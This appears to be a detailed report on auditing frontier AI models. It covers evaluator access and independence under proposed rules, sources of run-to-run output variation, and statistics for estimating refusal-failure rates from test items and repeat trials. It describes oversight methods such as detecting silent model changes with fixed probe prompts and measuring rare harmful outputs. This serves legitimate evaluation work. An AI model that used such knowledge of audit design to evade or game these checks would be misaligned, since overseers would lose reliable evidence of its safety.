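An embedded evaluator with access to internal systems could find the runs that a developer left out when it reported only its best result. Re-scoring can't reveal those runs. In *Send Them In*, Leicht makes a broader case for embedding evaluators, arguing that many of the gravest risks come from decisions inside a company, such as how to set up a training run, and that the time to intervene may be long before release.

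A finding that rests on privileged access, such as internal logs that only one organization can see, is hard for anyone else to repeat. The letter's call for several evaluators would help if at least two of them tested the same claim. The signatories also describe embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, not a replacement.

The table compares the main texts on the six needs. The two middle columns are the FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit.

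| Auditor's need | European Commission Code, Appendix 3 | Yearly compliance audit | Licensed verifier | AI Evaluator Forum letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | No duty | No duty | No duty | No specific condition |
| Inference settings | Adequate access, with computing power and tools suited to the test | Reasonably necessary access to systems | Reasonably necessary access to systems | Same systems and tools as senior staff |
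| Raw outputs | Past results, where appropriate | Access, but possibly no copies | Access, and five years' storage of supporting materials | Same data as senior staff |
| Scoring code | Test sets, where appropriate; no mention of code | Reasonably necessary records | Reasonably necessary records | Same tools as senior staff |
| Query budget | Enough computing power for re-runs; usually 20 business days or more | No figure | No figure | No figure |
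| Right to publish | None | Developer publishes a redacted report | Developer publishes a redacted report | Evaluator publishes after a time-limited redaction process |

None of these texts requires a developer to keep the tested version available, so an auditor should secure that by contract. The contract should name the exact version, say how long the developer will keep it running, and guarantee the auditor a minimum number of requests. It should also list the records the auditor may keep and pass to a second laboratory. The Forum cites its AEF-1 standard as an example of standardized terms and reports early adoption.

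### Who controls the findings

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of companies that choose them, pay them and control their access. Aswad (October 2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem. In a compliance audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. For licensed verifiers, the bill requires Commerce to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and a strict verifier could lose business to a more lenient one. To counter this, the bill would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported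 the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model they had assessed. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take on the work without some protection, but the bill would remove one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful. It also doesn't clearly cover the lawsuits that the Forum's signatories worry developers might bring against evaluators over unflattering reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

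The online essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluation organizations aren't truly independent and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from developers. The second criticism is fair for tests that a model passes unless someone finds a failure. It has less force under a decision rule, such as the upper-bound rule, that fails a model unless the evidence shows it meets the limit.

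A shortage of qualified evaluators would weaken any of these arrangements. The EU Code lets a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator go ahead without an external evaluation. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with capacity to take on the work. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), most of the expertise is now inside the companies, and the bill would help solve the shortage by creating a market for independent verification. The bill would also require a yearly government report on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

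Developers have good reasons for some limits on access. A model without safeguards would be dangerous if stolen from an evaluator, and a published transcript of a successful weapons request could help the next person who tries. Brundage and colleagues, who want much stronger audits, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security think tank, consulted 39 experts from government, industry and civil society about the risks of different types of access and how to reduce them. Technical methods can also let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets.

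These are better reasons for withholding particular prompts, outputs and model files than for withholding results. The number of failures, the number of trials and the decision rule would help an attacker little, yet developers and their partners don't always release even those. In one collaboration on private testing, Google DeepMind staff stressed that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The partners published their method but no score for the Google model involved, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

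Redaction rules can draw this distinction. The Forum's signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish the verifier's report and justify each redaction. The verifier would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep an unfavorable result from the government. State and federal officials could challenge a redaction as too broad, and Commerce would have 30 days to review it. Customers and outside researchers couldn't challenge redactions, so they would depend on those officials to notice when a missing number was important.

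## Fixing the system under test and tracing why its outputs vary

An auditor with a named model version and permission to query it can rerun a test and still get different outputs for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Some of the variation comes from the serving stack, meaning the hardware, numerical format and software used to run the model. Some comes from updates the developer makes during the test. In tests of agents, outputs also vary because the web pages and files the agents work with change.

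Random sampling is the most obvious reason outputs vary. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero should remove this source of variation, but outputs can still differ because the model often doesn't compute the same scores each time.

### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because it rounds each intermediate result (1.002, 1.003, then 1.004) to 1.00. If it instead adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1.00 from the first pair and 0.007 from the second, and their sum, 1.007, rounds to 1.01.

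The order of addition also changes results in the numerical formats used to run language models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, but adding 1.0 to one of them first gives exactly 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

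A model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score, and adding them in a different order can change the score slightly. At temperature zero, this matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The decoder picked a different word in each run, and the two answers diverged from there.

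A fixed seed fails for the same reason. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, "look up the order" takes up the first 63.7% of the range between 0 and 1, so a draw of 0.6365 selects it. If rounding lowers that probability to 63.6%, the same draw selects "escalate the case". *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs of four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. A model that is almost certain to refuse a request should therefore be steadier than one with a roughly even chance of refusing.

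### How other users' requests change an answer

Rounding makes the order of calculations matter, but it doesn't explain why that order changes between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The post also gives evidence against a common theory that the variation arises because a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, finishes its parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

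*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. When a request arrives alone, the software splits its numbers between the processors so that neither sits idle, and they calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each processor takes whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. With the three-digit numbers above, a request gets 1.01 when it runs alone and 1.00 when it runs with others. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the change looks random to them.

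Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

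The company then replaced the model's operations with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences, since the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same.

The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after one improvement. Thinking Machines Lab had put little work into speed at that point.

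A grader would treat the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace alike because both are correct, but other differences can change a score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. It also reports that final answers are often much more stable than wording. An auditor comparing two runs should therefore count changed verdicts as well as changed texts.

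### Numerical format and hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the serving stack alone can change a test score. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated the tests in three numerical formats. Bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits, but float16 keeps more digits of each number, and the 32-bit format keeps many more. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

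| Model and test | Bfloat16 | Float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 (mathematics) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench-Easy (programming) | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |

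A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 results means that the best and worst set-ups were at least 17 points apart, even though the model hadn't changed. A developer could have reported the highest score in good faith, and an auditor with different GPUs could have accused the developer of exaggerating.

The largest figure comes from combining a small benchmark with long answers. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The same model's scores varied by only about one point on the 500 problems of MATH500. The two DeepSeek models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives small differences more chances to change a word. In bfloat16, the length of the first model's AIME'24 answers had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across set-ups.

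The experiments covered mathematics and programming, so they don't show how far a refusal rate would move. A plain refusal is short and often begins with the first few words, so rounding should be less likely to affect it. The risk is greater for a model that reasons at length before refusing or complying, and for a test with few items.

Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation, as the last two rows show, but it doubles the memory needed for the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32. An auditor should be careful with either method if customers use a 16-bit version, because the audit would test a slightly different system from the one the claim describes.

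Yuan and colleagues recommend the 32-bit format for a single run at temperature zero. If computing power allows, they prefer repeating runs with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars. Rounding then adds to the sampling variation, so the auditor needs more repeats.

Batch-invariant software doesn't guarantee identical outputs on different hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may return different values, even if each gives consistent results. Zhao and colleagues exclude the same changes from their guarantee, along with changes in numerical format and in the number of GPUs sharing the model. Two laboratories that want identical outputs therefore need the same hardware as well as the same code.

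### What deterministic serving costs

Since the Thinking Machines experiment, the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, have added deterministic modes. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant operations cut the tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. In one test with 32 simultaneous requests, the time to generate one token for each request rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

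*LLM-42* (2026) reports another drawback when only some requests need repeatable outputs. With 11 requests on a server, one that required determinism forced the whole batch through the slower operations, and output fell by 56%. An auditor with a dedicated server and a few thousand requests can usually accept that slowdown, but a provider that serves the auditor alongside paying customers has good reason to refuse requests for determinism.

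Zhao and colleagues avoid much of the slowdown by controlling the batch instead of the arithmetic. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of one fixed size, filling empty places with dummy entries. This makes the fast standard operations add numbers in the same order every time, apart from two that needed special treatment. CoRun also ties the stream of random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so a seed produces the same random numbers even if the request moves. Generating a token for each of the 32 requests took 32.6 milliseconds. Across the models and workloads they tested, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant serving.

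Auditors shouldn't assume that a "deterministic" setting works on every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing raw token scores bit by bit as they changed the batch size, split prompts into pieces, and let the server reuse stored work from earlier requests. They also compared scores computed while the model wrote an answer with scores computed when it read the same answer back.

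On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched every time. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between the scores from writing and those from reading back. On Gemma 3 4B, all four set-ups had mismatches in every category. A mismatch doesn't always change a word, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every one as a bug. But an auditor who has promised exact reproduction needs to test the deterministic mode on the actual model first.

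The paper's own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A machine-checked proof shows that scheduling and stored work don't alter its scores, given some assumptions about the underlying software. On an H200 GPU, Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or standard serving. The proof covers only consistency, so a faulty server can still return the same wrong scores every time.

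### What hosted interfaces let an auditor control

Auditors who test a commercial model through its public interface can't choose the hardware, the format or the batch size. They have also lost some of the controls they once had.

According to an older version of its documentation, Anthropic used to let users set the temperature but warned that even at 0.0 the results would "not be fully deterministic". Its current reference page, *Create a Message*, lists no setting for temperature or seed. According to LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many model providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a user requests any temperature other than the default.

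The main remaining control is the effort level, which influences how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists five levels, with "high" as the default. Users can't turn the reasoning off, and the model sets the amount for each request, so an auditor can limit this source of variation but not remove it.

OpenAI introduced its best-effort seed setting in 2023. OpenAI's guide describes a system fingerprint, a code returned with each answer. The code changes when OpenAI alters the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. According to the guide, outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft offers the same two features for models on its Azure cloud service, but calls some variation "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

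OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user points out that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface and left it out of the newer Responses interface. OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects and warns that the available settings differ between models, especially newer reasoning models. An auditor should therefore check whether the exact model accepts a seed before registering a plan that depends on one.

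Some older Anthropic models have a date in their name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, but the newest, such as claude-fable-5-2, don't. An undated name may still refer to a model that never changes, but the auditor should get the developer to confirm that in writing. The example response on Anthropic's reference page includes the model's name, region and speed mode, but no code that identifies the serving stack.

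A setting called fallback can spoil a refusal test. Claude Fable 5.1 runs behind safety classifiers, separate filters that can decline a request. If the user has turned on fallback, the server sends declined requests to another model, such as Claude Opus 5. An auditor who leaves it on may record Opus 5's answers as Fable 5.1's. Fallback is off by default, and the run record should show that it stayed off.

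### Changes to a hosted model during the test

Joshi and colleagues warn that providers may silently replace the model behind an unchanged name. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened it to save computing power. Anthropic denied that any changes it made were meant to redirect computing resources to other projects. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool.

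An auditor can't tell from complaints like these whether the model changed, a default changed, or the tasks happened to be harder. A better check is to send a small set of fixed prompts many times at the start, middle and end of the test. If the share of refusals on those prompts shifts by more than chance would explain, something in the system has changed, and the auditor shouldn't pool the results from before and after. This check only detects changes that affect those prompts, so the set should include some that the model sometimes but not always refuses.

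Stating every setting in each request also helps, because the provider can change the defaults. When an auditor compares two models, alternating between them throughout the test prevents heavy traffic or a server update from affecting only one of them.

### Agents, tools and changing environments

An agent can behave differently even when its model computes exactly the same scores, because something around the model has changed. Hydari and Iqbal trace this variation through several layers. The scaffold may put different memories or retrieved documents into the prompt. A time-out may trigger a retry. A database or web page may return new information, which fixing the random seed cannot prevent.

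One suggestion is to freeze the prompt, memory and tool list, and to replace live services with saved copies or recorded replies. Recorded replies cover only the actions the agent took in the original run, so if a stochastic agent searches for something new in a later trial, there is nothing to return. A working copy of the environment, such as a database restored to the same state before every trial, can respond to new actions. It takes more work to build, and if it is unrealistic, the model may recognize that it is being tested.

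Hosted agents run on their provider's scaffold, which also changes. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI made compaction, the step that shortens long conversations, run in the background by default for its hosted agents. An audit that ran across that date on default settings would have tested two different scaffolds. A setting restores the earlier behavior, but only auditors who read the change log would know to use it. Where a tool or add-on offers both a numbered version and "latest", the auditor should choose the numbered version.

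### Tracing a difference to its cause

On a server the auditor controls, a short series of tests can separate most of these causes. Each step changes one condition:

1. Send one prompt repeatedly at temperature zero, with no other requests on the server and no reuse of stored work. The outputs should be identical. If they aren't, look for something in the input that changes, such as the date or a tool's reply.
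2. Send the same prompt alongside different numbers of other requests. New differences point to batch size.
3. Repeat the second step in 32-bit format. If most of the differences disappear, rounding caused them.
4. Return to the original format and change the GPU type or software version, to learn how far another laboratory's results might drift.
5. Restore the original set-up and the temperature that users get. Run the prompt with one fixed seed, then with many different ones, to see how much variation comes from sampling.

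With a hosted model, the auditor can test only the parts that the interface exposes. Token probabilities help if the provider supplies them. If two outputs diverge where the top tokens had nearly equal probabilities, rounding is a plausible cause. If the same token had a 99% probability in the first run and 60% in the second, a changed model or prompt is more likely. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive a model's outputs are.

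### Choosing exact or statistical reproduction

Exact reproduction is practical when the auditor, or a developer working under the auditor's supervision, controls the whole serving stack. It is useful in disputes about particular outputs. If a developer denies that its model produced weapon-building instructions, regenerating them token for token is far more convincing than showing that the model sometimes produces something similar. Exact reproduction also helps engineers confirm that a fix changed the intended output.

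Statistical reproduction is the better choice for claims about failure rates, and it is the only option with most hosted models. It doesn't require a second laboratory to own the same GPUs, and it tests the system with the variation that customers experience.

Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the standard. They argue that deterministic tests underestimate risk because rare harmful answers appear only when evaluators take many samples and vary the wording. They would judge a model by whether the distribution and meaning of its answers stay stable.

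The objection is right about tests at temperature zero. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses a prompt, and the probability of refusal is 98%. At temperature zero the model refuses every time, so the measured failure rate is 0%. At temperature 1, users get a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts. A temperature-zero test can also overstate the failure rate. If the probability of compliance is 60%, the test records failure every time, although users at temperature 1 would get a refusal in 40% of attempts.

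But determinism doesn't require temperature zero. On a deterministic server, an auditor can run 1,000 trials at the normal temperature, each with a different seed. The answers will vary as they do for users, so rare failures can appear, and anyone with the same set-up and the list of seeds can regenerate each one. Joshi and colleagues themselves call exact repeatability "extremely valuable" for debugging and some scientific audits. This is the best option when it is available, because the auditor can use the same trials to estimate the failure rate and provide evidence for each failure.

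The deterministic server may still differ from the one customers use. The auditor can check by sending some of the same items through the public interface and comparing the failure rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the claim about public use should be based on the public results.

### Checklist for the test plan

The middle columns apply when the auditor controls the relevant part of the system. When the provider controls it, the auditor can only record the items in the last column.

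| Source of variation | Fix | Vary deliberately | Only note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature and other inference settings, at the values users get | The seed, with a new one for each trial | Any missing seed or temperature setting |
| Reasoning | Effort level and token limit | Effort level, if the claim covers several | Number of reasoning tokens in each answer |
| Prompt | Exact text, including the system prompt | Wording, as separate test items | Hidden instructions the provider may add |
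| Batch size | Deterministic mode, after a trial on the actual model | Number of simultaneous requests | Date and time of each request |
| Numerical format | The format customers use | 32-bit, as a check on rounding | An undisclosed format |
| Hardware and software | GPU type and number, software versions | A second type of GPU | Region, speed mode and any system fingerprint |
| Model version | Exact name, with fallback off | Nothing within one test | Shifts in the answers to the fixed prompts |
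| Agent's tools and environment | Tool versions, memory, and files and databases restored before each trial | Realistic changes, such as a failed tool call | Live web pages, time-outs and changes to a hosted scaffold |

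## Choosing how many test items and repeat trials to run

Even after an auditor fixes every setting they can, the model will sometimes refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. More trials give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but they cost money, and some add much less evidence than others. The number of trials an audit needs depends mostly on how low a failure rate the developer claims and whether each trial uses a new test item.

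### What a test with no failures can show

If a model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after no failures is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small rates, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the warning that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero.

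To claim a failure rate under L, an auditor needs log(0.05)/log(1 − L) clean trials, rounded up (*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, 2026). That is 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

A model that fails once in those 299 trials doesn't pass, even if its true failure rate is well below 1%. An auditor can instead plan a larger test that allows a few failures. The table compares three such plans. In each, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

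| Independent trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 913 | 4 | over 99% | 96% | 52% |

The smallest test is enough for a model that almost never fails, but a model that fails 0.5% of the time would need a larger test, of roughly 1,950 trials with 12 failures allowed, to have an 80% chance of passing.

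### Why 100 items tried ten times are not 1,000 independent trials

Suppose an auditor has only 100 items, runs each one ten times and sees no failures. If these were 1,000 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. But repeat trials of the same item tend to turn out alike, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards once will probably do so again. After the model has refused a prompt several times, another refusal provides little information about the other prompts in the class.

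Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between items. At ρ = 0 it makes no difference which item the auditor tries, and at ρ = 1 each item gives the same result every time. With T trials on each of n items, the effective number of independent trials is

nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 182 independent trials (1,000/5.5). The upper bound rises to about 1.6%, so the test no longer supports a claim of "under 1%".

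The formula is approximate here because statisticians derived it for averages, not for tests with no failures. At ρ = 0.5, the exact bound could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.5%, depending on how failures are spread across items. The approximation is therefore slightly conservative.

An auditor can't estimate ρ, the correlation between repeat trials of the same item, from a test with no failures. If every outcome is a refusal, the results don't vary between or within items, so they fit any value of ρ. The auditor could borrow an estimate from a similar test that did produce failures, perhaps on a weaker model, but would have to justify the comparison. Without such an estimate, it is safest to assume ρ = 1 and count items instead of trials. One hundred items with no failures then give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, however many times the auditor repeated each one.

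A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. They measured whether agents answered correctly, so their figures are only a rough guide to refusals.

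The next table uses the formula with ρ = 0.5 to show how repeats increase the total number of trials an auditor needs to support "under 1%" with no failures.

| Trials per item | Items needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 225 | 450 |
| 5 | 180 | 900 |
| 10 | 165 | 1,650 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the auditor would need 150 items. If the items are a random sample from the class and each is run once, the auditor doesn't need to know ρ, because the trials are independent no matter how much the items differ. Light rewordings of one template don't count as separate items for this purpose.

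### A claim about the test set or about the wider class

The repeats are more useful if the claim is only about those 100 items. With the items fixed, each attempt is a separate draw, so 1,000 attempts without a failure support an average failure rate below 0.3% on that set. They don't support a claim that the rate is below 1% on similar prompts.

This distinction is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), which defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all the questions that could have been in that set. Keller and colleagues tested 22 advanced models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

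Generalized accuracy is more uncertain than benchmark accuracy because the choice of questions is another source of chance. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also examines a common formula for error bars, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. This formula is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the error bars for benchmark accuracy too wide. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of accuracy to estimate before choosing a formula, and a claim about a class of weapons requests requires generalized accuracy.

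Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds of success on question i are

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a − dᵢ

where a is the model's ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty. The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. This is a standard way to handle results that come in groups. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how defense testers use it to allow for a weapon system performing better on some days than others, so that a few days of testing can support a more general conclusion.

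In NIST's data, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower error bars. The model also separated inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question from differences between questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid logic. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. A tester with more budget should therefore add new questions to the table task first, while repeat trials would help more with the logic task.

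The narrower error bars depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is risky when failures are rare. Suppose a typical prompt has a failure rate of 0.25%. If the log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the average failure rate is about 0.4%. If the standard deviation is 2, the average is about 1.4%, because a few prompts fail much more often. Only the first average meets a 1% limit, yet a test with few or no failures provides hardly any evidence about which standard deviation is right. For a claim about rare failures, the simple count of clean items is easier to defend. Mixed models are more useful when the test produces plenty of both passes and failures.

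### When to add items and when to add trials

For an average score on a wider class, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_b² + σ_w² / T) / n

where σ_b² is the variance between items, σ_w² is the variance between trials on the same item, T is the number of trials per item and n is the number of items. Adding items reduces both parts. Adding trials reduces only the second.

For a model with a 5% failure rate and ρ = 0.5, testing 200 items once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1.5 percentage points. Running five trials per item lowers it to 1.2 points, while running the same 1,000 trials on 1,000 different items lowers it to 0.7. Even unlimited repeats on the original 200 items can't lower it below 1.1.

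Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that a tester with a fixed number of trials should use as many items as possible before repeating any. But they also give a simpler error formula that treats all the trials as independent. In the example above, with 200 items tried five times each, that formula gives an error of 0.7 points, while the correct figure for the wider class is 1.2. An auditor who sees suspiciously narrow error bars in a developer's report should check for this mistake.

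*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) supports the advice about items with an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Making each call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding items first and then new prompt wordings. Once the tester had used every item, sampling more wordings still reduced the error.

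Repeats are worth paying for when new items are expensive. For average scores, the best number of trials per item is roughly

T = √(cost of a new item / cost of a trial × σ_w² / σ_b²)

If an expert charges $50 to write and check a prompt, a trial costs 50 cents, and results vary as much between trials of the same item as between items (in variance), the best number of trials per item is ten. If a trial also costs $50, as it might for an agent that works for hours, the best number is one. An auditor also needs repeats when the claim concerns many attempts at the same request, or when one item looks suspicious.

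A few repeats are useful even when new items are the better use of the budget, because without repeats the auditor can't measure the model's inconsistency. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each. If the model always gives the same result on a given task, one run per task produces the exact score for all 4,400 planned runs. But the tester wouldn't know the results were consistent, and would have to report a wide uncertainty range in case the other four runs differed.

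Their solution is to run all 880 tasks once, then run a random quarter of them a second time, for a total of 1,100 outputs. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the range around the score can be narrower. In tests on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this method gave narrower ranges on average for 15 of 16 model set-ups than picking 1,100 runs at random. The median reduction was 30.6%. The guarantee covers only the score on the planned runs, so an auditor would still have to add the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

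If a judge model favors one system over another, running more items or trials will not correct the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces it.

### How much agents vary from run to run

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of run-to-run variation in coding agents. The study tested all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Each combination was run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents try to fix real software faults, for a total of 60,000 recorded attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations.

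Even at temperature zero, a small change in wording could decide the outcome. In one pair of runs, an agent wrote the same 93 tokens before its wording diverged. It then searched a single file in one run and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other run, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

These results let an auditor work out how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two systems, at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

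2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

runs, where SD is the standard deviation between runs. The median SD in the experiment was 1.5 points, so a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per system and a 1-point gap takes 36. Halving the gap quadruples the work. The same calculation shows how hard it is to compare low failure rates. Telling a 0.5% rate from a 1% rate takes about 4,700 independent trials on each system.

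Nine runs of 500 tasks can show that one agent is better than another on those tasks without settling whether it would also be better on new ones. For one agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on average, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. It would have been 2.1 if every task had been equally hard for the agent. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.5 between runs' results on the same task, so the choice of tasks adds about as much uncertainty to the score as a single run does.

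Smaller studies show how easily results from a few runs can mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison in which one set-up led another by 0.054 after a single run. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and the task that had contributed most of the original lead showed no difference. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys 171 published results for methods that improve agents automatically and finds a median lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competitor. Detecting a lead that size would take about 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, depending on the benchmark, but only 6 of the 171 results were averaged over more than one run.

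Auditors need even more runs when each run covers only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) reported 584 runs in which coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the six pairings' averages. When they compared three runs of one agent with three of another on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the differences they saw between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent. Bjarnason and colleagues needed fewer runs because each of theirs averaged results across 500 tasks.

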